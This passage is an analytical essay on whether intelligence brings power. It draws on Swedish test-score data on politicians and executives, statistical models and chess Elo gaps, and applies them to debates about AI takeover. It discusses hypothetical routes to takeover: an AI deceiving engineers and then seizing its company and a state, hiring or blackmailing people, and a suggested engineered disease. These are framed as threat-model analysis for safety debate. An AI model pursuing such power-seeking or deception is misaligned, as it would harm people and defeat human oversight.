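Pay is a poor measure of power. In the Swedish table a mayor earns about as much as a doctor, but the mayor leads a municipality. Swedish municipalities run schools and elderly care, and together they spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workforce. The top 1% of earners in a country are also a very large group, and most of them control little beyond their own department or practice. Wage data can also leave out company owners, whose wealth is in shares and who can dismiss the chief executive.

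Occupational prestige is an even worse measure of power. Keuschnigg and colleagues also used a standard prestige scale and found a similar but weaker levelling off in cognitive ability. But as Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* points out, the upper end of that scale includes dentists, mathematicians and university teachers as well as heads of government.

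Elected office comes closer, though imperfectly. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet mayors have lower test scores. So if politicians are ranked by influence, test scores rise with each rank except the last, where they fall from member of parliament to mayor.

Some people also have influence without high pay or elected office. Von Neumann helped shape American nuclear policy as an adviser and later as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and a study of politicians and top earners would miss nearly all of that influence. Inventors can also be influential, because inventions can change the world more than most laws do, although the inventor rarely decides how. Terviö mentions a study by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of the Finnish men with the top score on the visual reasoning test became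 inventors, against fewer than 1% of men below the median.

All of these data also come from rich, peaceful democracies. We have no comparable test score for Stalin, and the skills that help someone survive a party purge are probably different from the ones that help in a Swedish municipal election.

### How many geniuses should one expect in power?

Premise 2 is that if intelligence were a main source of power, the most intelligent people would hold the most power. This is a statistical claim, and simple arithmetic shows that it is wrong for any realistic strength of the link between intelligence and power.

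Suppose that power and ability both follow bell curves and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. People who are z SDs above average in power will then be, on average, only

r × z

Powerful people are generally above average in ability, but power also depends on other things. Those who reach the very top tend to have had a good deal of everything, including luck, so most of them do not need to be extreme in any one thing.

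In Sweden, for example, if the 349 members of parliament were the 349 most powerful of about 7 million adults, they would be the top one in 20,000. On a bell curve, that group starts about 3.9 SD above the average in power, and its members average about 4.1 SD above it. With r = 0.2, their expected ability is 0.2 × 4.1, or about +0.82 SD. The observed figure is about +0.84 SD.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because some value of r will always fit a single number. The assumptions are very crude. Most members of parliament are clearly not among the 349 most powerful Swedes, a group that would include industrialists, union leaders and senior officials. Nobody has a unit for power or evidence that it follows a bell curve. The exercise can still show roughly how strong a link is consistent with the data. If members of parliament are only the top one in 1,000 (average z about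 3.4), the r that fits is 0.25. If they are the top one in 100, it is a little over 0.3.

The data on executives lead to a similar estimate. The ratios that Adams and colleagues report imply that around 145 men in the sample, or about one in 9,000, ran large companies. If these men held the most power in business, their average power would be a little under 4 SD above the mean, and their average ability of about +0.95 SD would imply a correlation between ability and power of about 0.24. Voters and boards of directors choose people in very different ways, so it's somewhat reassuring that the two estimates are close.

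A much stronger correlation between intelligence and power would be obvious in the data. If r were 0.5, members of parliament would average about 2 SD above the population. Barak and Edelman's figure of 3 SD would require an r of about 0.7, which would nearly mean that power depends mostly on reasoning ability. They are right that the data rule this out, but few people who worry about AI need to believe it.

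Ability scores from Finland are one clear sign that the bell-curve model is wrong in detail. The model predicts that ability varies about as much among the powerful as among everyone else, and that about one member of parliament in five is below average. But in Finland the middle half of the top 1% of earners spans only 0.9 SD, compared with about 1.5 SD for the middle half of men in the lower part of the earnings range. Very low scores are also nearly absent at the top. This pattern looks more like an entry requirement than a steady advantage. People need a certain level of ability to be considered, and other things then decide who among them succeeds, which is roughly what Adams and colleagues meant by "necessary but not sufficient".

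The second problem with premise 2 is that geniuses are rare. If ability follows a bell curve, about 250,000 of the 8 billion people alive are geniuses, more than 4 SD above average, and about 1.1 billion are moderately bright, between 1 and 2 SD above average. The moderately bright outnumber the geniuses by more than 4,000 to one. Even if each genius were 100 times as likely to become a ruler as each moderately bright person, there would be only about one genius ruler for every 43 moderately bright ones. If the world's roughly 200 heads of government all came from these two groups, four or five would be geniuses.

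In that world, genius by construction multiplies a person's chances of becoming a leader by 100. But somebody who saw 195 leaders who were merely bright might well conclude that genius doesn't help in politics. Premise 2 involves the same confusion between how many rulers are geniuses and how much genius helps.

The factor of 100 was generous, however. Under the earlier model with r = 0.2, a person above +4 SD is only about eight times as likely to reach the top one in 20,000 as someone between +1 and +2 SD. There would then be about one ruler from above +4 SD for every 500 from the larger group.

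Few geniuses would rule whether or not intelligence mattered much, so their rarity among the powerful doesn't show that intelligence hardly matters. But the correlation of 0.2 between reasoning ability and power is weak. Differences in reasoning ability account for only about 4% of the variation in power (0.2 squared). A person 3 standard deviations above average in ability would, on average, be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in power, or ahead of roughly 73% of people. Such a person would be about 11 times as likely as someone of average ability to reach the top one in 20,000, but the chance would still be only about 1 in 2,500.

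So the objector can replace Chollet's premise 2 with the more modest claim that if academic ability were a main source of power among people, powerful people would average far more than 1 SD above the population mean. As far as we can tell from the rough model, that claim is true, and step 3 follows from it. The conclusion then applies only to the range in which people differ, which may be narrow compared with the distance between people and a superintelligence.

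### Luck and early success

So far the model has treated everything other than ability as unexplained variation. In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu modeled one possible source of that variation. Their model predicts that the people at the very top may be less able, on average, than the people just below them.

In a thought experiment, many players each make a long series of attempts, and their chance of success depends partly on skill and partly on how their earlier attempts went. If earlier attempts have no effect, the number of successes follows skill closely. If they have a strong effect, a player who wins the first few attempts by luck will probably go on winning. Oikofuge explains that, in that case, the most skilled players gain little from early luck, since they would have won most of the time anyway, and there are very few of them. Moderately skilled players are far more numerous,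 and the lucky ones among them win often enough to fill most of the places at the top.

Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, add that success leads to further success much more strongly in some settings than in others, and that these differences can be larger than the differences in skill. An extreme result then mainly shows that someone was in a setting where this effect is strong. The "second best" players depended less on the effect and have the highest average skill.

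Their best illustration comes from pop music. Among 8,297 acts in the American singles charts from 1980 to 2008, those that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only about number 40 to 45. The acts with the best prospects had peaked between numbers 22 and 30. A record company that signs whoever is at number one is therefore paying mostly for luck that won't be repeated.

Political careers plausibly work similarly. Someone who narrowly wins a seat at 30 gets a salary, a staff, a platform and the attention of the party leadership, while an equally good candidate who narrowly loses goes back to practising law. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party, a job his rivals regarded as dull administration. It let him decide who got which post, and the people he appointed later voted for him.

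Liu and Tsay also describe an older model, published by the organisation theorist James March in 1991, that may fit dictators even better. When many competitors fight for a single prize, the winner tends to be whoever takes the biggest risks, even if those risks are bad on average, because the many who took them and failed drop out of sight. For every revolutionary who came to rule a country, many others ended up in prison or dead, so a careful, intelligent person might decide not to try.

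The evidence that ability dips at the very top is mixed. Liu and Tsay cite the Swedish earnings study as an example, and the slight drop among the top 1% does look like what the model predicts. But Finland and Norway show the reverse, though luck and early success presumably count for about as much there. The Swedish politicians' scores don't dip either, unless one puts mayors at the top. The model shows only that a dip could happen, not that one usually does.

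It is much safer to claim only that early luck, when it compounds, weakens the link between ability and success, whether or not it produces a dip. This counts against premise 2, because it is another reason geniuses would be scarce in high office even if ability helped at every step. But it also supports Grace's doubt that Charlotte, who is more intelligent, would overtake David, who starts with more. If success mostly leads to more success, David's lead grows, and Charlotte, like a new AI, would need either a great deal of luck or a large enough advantage in ability to overcome it.

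### People who do not want power

The most popular explanation for why clever people don't rule is that they don't want to. If this explanation is right, premise 2 fails for a reason unrelated to statistics.

The executive data allow a rough check on whether preference explains who reaches the top. About two-thirds of the Swedish men whose traits were better than those of the median large-company executive had not gone into management. Many were engineers, doctors, academics or IT specialists, and preference probably explains a good part of that. But the other third were managers, and there were more than 100 of them for each man at the top of a large company. Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone cannot explain who gets there. Some of these managers no doubt preferred to keep their jobs and their free time, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

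Swedish elections provide another check, because everyone on a ballot has shown at least some interest in office. Even the losing candidates scored about a quarter of an SD above the population average, whereas candidates should score below average if able people simply avoid politics. The more able candidates also went further, with members of parliament scoring more than half an SD higher than those who failed to win a council seat. The comparison is imperfect because many people low on a party's list are there to fill it up and don't want to be prime minister. Still, lack of interest can't be the whole reason the link between ability and power is weak.

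Lower pay doesn't seem to keep able people out of politics either, at least in Sweden. Politicians there earned more than the general population before taking office, so they had more to give up. Mayors had the same test scores as the chief executives of medium-sized companies but earned about a third less. Dal Bó and colleagues report that many Swedes go into politics because they care about policy or enjoy the company of people who do. Those motives have little to do with wanting to dominate anyone.

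The appeal to motive can also be used against people who worry about AI. If great intelligence in humans often comes without any wish for power, the same might be true of machines. Cegłowski drew this conclusion from the example of his roommate. In a talk published on *Idle Words*, he suggested that an AI might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. He also argued that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, so a machine supposedly devoted to making paper clips would be more likely to write poems about them than to conquer the world to make more.

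LeCun has remarked that the smartest people are not the chiefs. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued more generally in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He says that intelligence and the drive to dominate occur together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, and that an engineer who builds an intelligent machine need not build in the drive.

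Pinker is right that an intelligent being need not desire power for its own sake, and most people who worry about AI agree. They reply that an AI would still have reason to seek power if it had some other goal that power helps with, as money and influence help with most goals. Someone who wants to cure malaria, for example, has good reason to want a large budget that nobody can cancel.

People also have goals that power would help them achieve, but most never seek it. A political career takes decades, usually fails, and takes time they would rather spend on their work or with their children. How reassuring this is about AI depends on whether AI systems would have similar reasons not to seek power. An AI has no children or free time to give up, and its developer may train it to keep at a task long after a person would have quit. But a system with a modest task and a clear stopping point may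 have no use for more power than the task requires. The example of the idle roommate can't settle the question, because he had human reasons for being idle.

Ambition also need not be common to matter. If only one Swedish adult in 1,000 badly wanted to sit in parliament, there would still be about 20 of them for every seat, so average ambition is a poor guide in such cases. Similarly, most AI systems could be as unambitious as the roommate, and a few ambitious ones might still cause trouble, provided they were also able to win.

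## Differences among people and differences between people and AI

The scores of Swedish politicians and executives describe only people, so to conclude anything about AI, the objection needs premise 4, that what holds among humans also holds between humans and a more intelligent AI. The most common reply is that people differ very little from one another in intelligence, so we can learn almost nothing about a much larger gap by comparing them.

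### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known picture of this reply is in Yudkowsky's May 2008 blog post *My Childhood Role Model*, now on Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky drew a line much longer than the everyday scale of intelligence, which seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of his line, with a long empty stretch to the right. He noted that a chimpanzee could not tell which of the two men was the genius, but his main reason was anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both.

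The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had been imagining planet-sized computers at that end. He admits that he got this image from science fiction, and that fiction isn't evidence.

Bostrom used the same scale in *Superintelligence* to argue that AI might take decades to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Einstein soon afterwards. He also expected a superintelligence to compare to people roughly as people compare to mice. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, quotes Davis, who asked in response whether the comparison might be more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a vastly larger brain than a mouse but no control over the mouse.

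Yudkowsky's drawing shows the human range as narrow, with a lot of room above it. Critics have mostly disputed that the range is narrow, but the room above it matters more for premise 4.

### What a correlation of 0.2 leaves open

The reply from scale has a sound statistical core. Suppose that each unit of ability adds b units of power, that s is the spread (standard deviation) of ability in some group, and that e is the spread in power due to everything else, such as money and luck. If ability is unrelated to those other things, the share of the variation in power that ability explains is

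r² = b²s² / (b²s² + e²)

The top of the fraction is the variation that comes from ability, and the bottom is the total variation. So r depends on how much ability varies within the group as well as on how much it matters. Lungs are essential, but they explain little about who becomes president because they vary little from person to person.

In the rough model of Swedish politics, with r = 0.2, ability accounts for 4 parts in 100 of the variation in power and everything else for 96. If the spread of ability were ten times as wide, with b and e unchanged, the 4 parts would become 400, because s is squared, and the 96 would stay the same. Then r² would be 400/496, or about 0.81, and r about 0.9. Ability would largely determine who has more power, even though its influence is barely visible among people.

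A group with ten times the human spread could consist of equal numbers of people and AI systems, with the average AI 20 SD above the average person. At r = 0.2, each SD of ability corresponds to only 0.2 SD of power, so these systems would be about 4 SD above the average person in power. In the rough model, that is about the level of an average member of the Swedish parliament. This is a modest gain in power, given that such a system would be further above Einstein in ability than Einstein was above the village idiot. A single system with that much power would not amount to a takeover, which would require an even larger gap, a great many systems, or a value of b that rises with ability.

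The calculation also assumes that AI systems have, on average, as much money, as many allies and as many legal rights as people do. Grace doubts this, and a 4 SD disadvantage in those things would cancel the whole lead.

The most important assumption is that b stays the same far outside the range in which anyone has measured it. Even the top of the human range is poorly measured, since the Swedish army test could not distinguish among the highest scorers. Sceptics who believe in diminishing returns think b falls. If its average over the wider range were a tenth of its value among people, r would be back at 0.2. People who worry about AI can just as easily suppose that b rises, as they believe it did between chimpanzees and humans. The formula shows only that a weak correlation among people is compatible with either view, so premise 4 and its denial both need other support.

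It is also unclear what "20 SD" would mean, because IQ scores are based on how people rank against other people, and no population is large enough to contain someone 20 SD above its average. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, rejects the single scale altogether. It argues that AI is likely to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, with surprising mistakes even in areas where it excels. If so, s and b have to be estimated separately for each ability, and a plan that needs many abilities at once could fail because of the weakest one, however far ahead the system is in the rest.

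### How wide is the human range?

Grace rejects the premise of the reply from scale, that people are nearly identical in ability. *The range of human intelligence*, by Grace's research group AI Impacts, collects evidence against that premise. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. These figures measure output, and the group acknowledges that some of the difference presumably comes from training and interest.

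AI Impacts also answers the argument from anatomy. Runners all have nearly the same body design, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, and every generation of people has new harmful mutations, so people would differ noticeably in ability even if improving on the best human brain were extremely hard. This seems right, and it means that similar brains are poor evidence of similar ability. For the same reason, differences between people are weak evidence of how fast AI will improve.

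Chess allows a more exact comparison, because players have a numerical rating, called Elo, based on whom they beat. Beginners are rated about 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Grace notes that machines played at amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the level of the world champion until about 40 years later, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

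Even 1997 may be too early a date for computers overtaking the best human chess players, since winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) compares ratings. A program had reached about 800 by 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, when the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. By that measure, crossing the human range took about 49 years.

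AI took decades to advance in other games too. It needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level in Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). A summary by AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts, and about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

Progress in recognising objects in photographs went very differently. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person, and then only 3 more to match a trained one. This roughly fits Yudkowsky's drawing.

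All these timings are from 2020 or earlier, and most are for games. They also depend on how much money and computing power people put into each problem, so years are a poor measure of ability. Each system was built for one task, whereas a language model can improve at many tasks together, so it might pass through the human range much faster.

Still, Grace's evidence somewhat weakens the reply from scale. The formula depends on the size of the gap between people and AI as a multiple of the spread among people. If people already differ a great deal, a multiple of ten is harder to reach. But evidence about the human range can't rule it out, and AI Impacts explicitly leaves open how far intelligence can extend above the human level.

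### What a lead of 700 points means

Chess is one of the few areas where the room above the best humans has a number. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best chess programs above 3600, a lead of more than 700 points over Carlsen's record. The Elo formula converts a lead of d points into an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

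For d = 700, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.98 per game. In a 100-game match, the best human in history could expect to score a little under two points, perhaps with three draws and 97 losses.

The present gap may be larger. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) still lists Carlsen first in December 2026, with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026) lists the program Stockfish 18 at 3829 and 4093 in two variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish's ratings come from programs playing one another, so they can't be compared directly with human ratings. If Stockfish's true lead over Carlsen were 1,000 points, its expected score against him would be 99.7%.

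The chess ratings fit neither side's picture very well. The machines' lead over Carlsen, 700 to 1,000 points, is at most half the 2,000-point gap between him and a beginner. So the human range in chess is wide, as Grace maintains, and the machines are not unimaginably far beyond it. But the champion still has almost no chance of beating them. An AI would therefore not need a lead far larger than all human differences to win a direct contest nearly every time.

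Taking over the world differs from chess in several ways that favour people. Both sides in chess start with equal armies, so e is close to zero and skill decides nearly everything, whereas humanity would start with almost all the resources. Even in chess, the best program will lose with only a king against a king and queen if its opponent has learned the basic checkmate. People might also call in allies, change the rules or switch the AI off, none of which a chess player can do to an opponent.

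People could also use machines of their own. Grace argues that an advanced AI should be compared with humans who have good AI tools, not with unaided humans. A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish. But this helps only if people have tools about as strong as the AI, can trust them, and can consult them quickly enough.

The political scientist Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, adds that an AI would find it harder to practise taking over the world than to practise chess. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and the paperclip maximizer is Bostrom's imaginary AI that cares only about making paper clips.) Some later chess programs, such as AlphaZero in 2017, became superhuman by playing themselves repeatedly, which works because the simulated game is identical to the real one. To practise a takeover, an AI would need an accurate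 model of the world, which it could check only by acting in the world. Hanania is right about politics as a whole, but some useful parts of a takeover are more like chess. A hacker can practise on an exact copy of the target software, and the persuasion experiments already let researchers measure how well an AI changes real people's minds.

Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that chess also has a ceiling, at an Elo rating of around 4000. Friedel reasons that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a player who can always find the drawing moves won't lose to any opponent, however intelligent. The exact figure can't mean much, because Banks lists several programs rated above it in a chess variant, but the reasoning is plausible.

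Grace calls the room to improve above human level "headroom", and it varies a lot between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, and fork-making has very little, since people already make forks about as well as they can be made. Nobody knows how much headroom there is in politics or war, though Grace guesses that many tasks have a lot.

### Cats, emus and gnats

In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski uses cats to argue that even a large gap in intelligence doesn't always bring power. He imagines Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cat psychology for years and still fail if the cat didn't want to go in. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server, like Hawking, would have to talk others into doing what it wanted. In the next example, Einstein has a working body but has to resort to force, where his intelligence doesn't help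 him and the cat can use its claws.

In MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Matthew Gray replied that an AI with an internet connection doesn't need a body, because it can trade shares, send emails, rent computers and hire people. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay somebody on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. Einstein could have trained the cat with rewards, given enough time. Gray also argued that people are easier to influence than cats, since they act on abstract ideas and can be hired, persuaded or blackmailed through text alone.

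Both cat examples describe failure at a single, rather artificial task. Over the cat's whole life, the owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens. Hawking could also have asked an assistant to put the cat in the carrier, and getting other people to cooperate is a form of power.

But Hawking had assistants because he had a salary, a reputation and the support of a university. An AI would need some substitute for these, and Gray's example of hiring someone works only if the AI already has money and an account.

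Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace mentions that Einstein had no more power over his cat than the village idiot would have had. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's drawing, since differences between people hardly matter next to the difference between people and cats. Grace would also predict it, on the view that humans dominate other animals mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge. Either owner could use the doors, tinned food and vets that their society provides without having to invent them.

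Cegłowski's emu example involves a whole army. In 1932 Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered, most escaped, and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski jokes that the emus used guerrilla tactics and that Australia has never recovered.

This too was a failure at one task, by a small party with two machine guns. The government later paid a bounty for each bird, and hunters killed tens of thousands. Emus have survived on the mainland largely because nobody has made a serious effort to wipe them out. Smaller kinds of emu once lived on King Island and Kangaroo Island, but they died out within a few decades of the arrival of the first European settlers and sealers.

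In a reply for MIRI, Gray similarly argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene, so a population could eventually run out of females.

However, human brains hardly changed between the use of clubs and the use of poison. People gained knowledge, which rats can't accumulate in the same way. Gray's examples support the fear of an AI that is better than people at science and engineering, as he says. They are weaker evidence that a smarter mind would prevail without years of research and a lot of equipment.

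Grace's example is harder to answer. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. They lack this power altogether, and after millions of years they are no closer to getting it. Davis's example of the elephant and the mouse leads to the same conclusion, that even a very large gap in intelligence isn't sufficient by itself for control.

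However, an elephant can't design an insecticide, and being a cleverer elephant doesn't seem to help. In the formula, b appears to be close to zero over much of the animal range and much larger once a species can invent tools and pass on what it learns. The size of the gap in intelligence matters less than whether the more intelligent side can turn thought into technology, as AI systems that write software and do research already can. The elephant example therefore shows that a bigger gap doesn't always mean more power, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that is a better engineer than any person.

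### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Hanania accepts that AI could become very powerful but thinks that the returns to intelligence diminish steeply for most problems. He calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low. Some problems are too easy for extra intelligence to help. Once a person understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer won't make them understand it better. Other problems are too hard. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add anything.

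Some extreme goals are beyond any amount of intelligence. Hanania's example is getting Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. He argues that people overestimate intelligence because they focus on problems that some humans can solve and others can't, like writing a great novel. Those problems form a narrow band, and cleverness makes no difference outside it.

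But where the band lies depends on who is solving the problem, as in MIRI's example of the chimpanzees and the Moon. Hanania partly concedes this when he adds that intelligence can't achieve the feat in the Xi example "at least on the scales we're used to". Many things that no human could do in 1800 are now routine, though it took many people's work to make them so.

The Xi example is also unusually narrow, since it requires one exact outcome, including what Xi must dream of. A takeover could happen in many ways, and an AI could choose the easiest. One of Hanania's readers suggested that, instead of persuading anyone, an AI could engineer a deadly disease and a vaccine that protects people from it but is designed to blind them. Whether an AI could do that is a question about biology, so Hanania's doubts about manipulating politicians don't apply.

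Contests are another exception to diminishing returns. A better fork adds little once forks are good enough, but winning a contest depends on being better than the opponent. A chess program's moves may be only slightly better than Carlsen's on average, but the program still wins nearly every game. Grace makes this point about competition, but adds that if both sides improve, the gains can cancel out. A brilliant AI prosecutor facing a brilliant AI defence lawyer may win no more cases than prosecutors do today.

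Hanania's best argument doesn't depend on where the band lies. Suppose that an AI has no complete plan and outsmarts whoever is in its way at each stage. It fools a few engineers, then gains control of its company, then tries to control a state, and finally the world. Each stage is harder than the one before, and fooling engineers is little evidence that it could outsmart a government. Every delay also gives people time to respond and to build other AI systems that could oppose it. Hanania suggests that an AI that understood this might decide that conquest was not worth the risk and just make the paperclip company more efficient.

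The stages need not get harder in the way he describes, because each success brings resources for the next. An AI that controlled a large company would have money, staff and computers that it lacked when it was fooling engineers. Whether the AI's resources grow faster than the opposition depends a great deal on how early people notice what it is doing. If they notice while the AI controls only a few accounts, they can still switch it off.

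## Whether greater intelligence helps with long-range plans

The AI in Hanania's example has no complete plan and instead outsmarts whoever is in its way at each stage. Barak and Edelman argue that a complete plan would do an AI little good. They call such plans "three-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too elaborate for any person to follow, and they think the world is too unpredictable for them to be worthwhile.

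They also use this to explain why the cleverest people don't lead. Outcomes get harder to predict as plans reach further ahead and involve more people, so extra intelligence helps most in fields like engineering, law and medicine, where results come fairly soon, and least in running companies and countries.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense. It might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

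### How forecasts get worse with distance

Barak and Edelman sketch a curve in which forecast error grows the further ahead one predicts, then levels off at the error of some simple rule. A skilled forecaster does much better than an unskilled one at short range, but at long enough range both do only as well as the rule.

Barak and Edelman's main comparison is with the weather. Heavy computer simulation works best for forecasts of days to weeks. Further out, forecasts drift towards the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting behaves similarly. They also quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Like Hanania, Tetlock thinks effort helps most on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

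A little arithmetic shows why the returns diminish. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present doubles again and again. If the error starts at size ε and doubles every d days, it reaches the size E at which the forecast is useless after

T = d × log₂(E/ε)

days. Measuring the present ten times as accurately adds about 3.3 doublings. If errors double every two days, that buys less than a week of extra forecast, and the next week costs another tenfold improvement. Barak and Edelman don't claim that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They claim only that small differences at the start can matter a great deal, and that large numbers of people are hard to predict.

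Greater intelligence plausibly improves forecasts only up to a point, but that point depends on what is being forecast. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next January, but it is easy to predict that January will be colder than July. A long-range plan can rest on easy predictions like this, such as that money and computers will still be useful in five years.

Technology also seems easier to predict than politics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the forecast's technical predictions held up, including the progression from chatbots to AI agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. This is one forecast by one unusually good forecaster, so it can't show where the gains from greater forecasting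 ability level off in either area. But it suggests that a takeover plan built mainly on technology could extend further into the future than one built on winning elections.

### What leaders' test scores can show

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish test data, in which doctors score well above mayors and members of parliament. They infer that doctors' work needs more of the ability these tests measure. But medical schools, unlike voters, choose people largely by their academic results, so the scores could differ just as much even if ability helped equally in both jobs.

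A better test would compare more and less able people doing the same job. The correlation between presidents' estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of them is evidence of this kind, and it tentatively suggests that intelligence helps in one of the jobs that most requires long-range planning. The Swedish data on executives don't fit the theory very well either. If intelligence mattered less as more people became involved, executives' average scores might be expected to be lower in bigger companies, but they are higher. This may be because the boards of big companies have more candidates to choose from, but then the scores reflect how companies choose their leaders, and politicians' scores could likewise reflect how politicians are chosen.

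Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection in a footnote. Companies already pay chief executives enormous sums, they reason, so if cleverer ones did better, companies would probably have hired them. This argument assumes that boards can tell who would do better, and Barak and Edelman weaken it themselves when they stress how hard that is. Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT, a rather similar company, and people still disagree about whether Jack Welch was good for General Electric. If a strategy takes ten years to show results, and those results depend partly on luck, boards could go on hiring the wrong people for a long time.

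One reader also disputed the essay's idea that scientists work on short horizons and leaders on long ones. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, the reader wrote, care mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. This is a good objection, but Hamilton could check each theorem along the way, which a prime minister can't do with a foreign policy. The important difference may be how soon people find out whether they are on the right track, rather than how far away the goal is.

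### An AI chief executive against a human one

Barak and Edelman compare AI with people at long-range strategy by imagining two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI.

In the first firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests others, but it has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human then decides. In the second firm, the AI follows a strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has examined an enormous tree of replies. The firm would benefit only if it kept to the strategy for years, so its owners would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this. They expect AI engineers to be far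 better than unaided human engineers, but they expect an AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that an AI could outperform a human chief executive without any deep strategy. Chief executives spend most of the day on decisions that don't require elaborate strategy, such as whom to promote or which supplier to drop, and an AI might make these slightly better and much faster. Barak and Edelman do consider an AI with superhuman "gut feeling" about what will work in the long run, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

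Anthropic tried something like an AI boss on a very small scale in 2025, when it let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money. It gave discounts to people who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A second phase with newer models went better. Neither phase is much evidence about plans that take years, because a shopkeeper would notice mistakes like these within days.

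Results on paid freelance work are much more impressive, but they concern short-term goals. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Barak and Edelman would have predicted this improvement, though perhaps not so soon, because a client can judge a freelance project on the day it arrives. The improvement is little evidence of how well AI would carry out a strategy that takes ten years to work.

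They also gave a technical reason to expect AI to have trouble learning long-range strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and gets a reward when it succeeds. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps, and that each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The chance of ever reaching the reward is then

(1 − q)^H

If a system has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

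Developers have partly got around this problem since 2022. They now use reinforcement learning widely on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and they can reward progress along the way. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. People learn much of their strategy from other people's experience rather than from repeated failures of their own, and a language model has read about far more of that experience than any executive has. Still, nobody has had time to find out whether this is enough to make an AI good at running a company for ten years.

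### Humans with AI tools as the opponent

Barak and Edelman conclude that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans aided by short-term AI. They accept for the sake of argument that a powerful AI with long-term goals exists, but they argue that a takeover would also require such AIs to be much more useful than any other kind in several important fields. Otherwise people could defend themselves with systems that write secure software or detect intrusions but have no long-term goals of their own.

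Grace favours a similar comparison. If long-range planning brings little advantage, humans and AI systems have similarly capable engineers and hackers and make similar forecasts. Being evenly matched in intelligence would then favour humanity, which would start with nearly all the resources.

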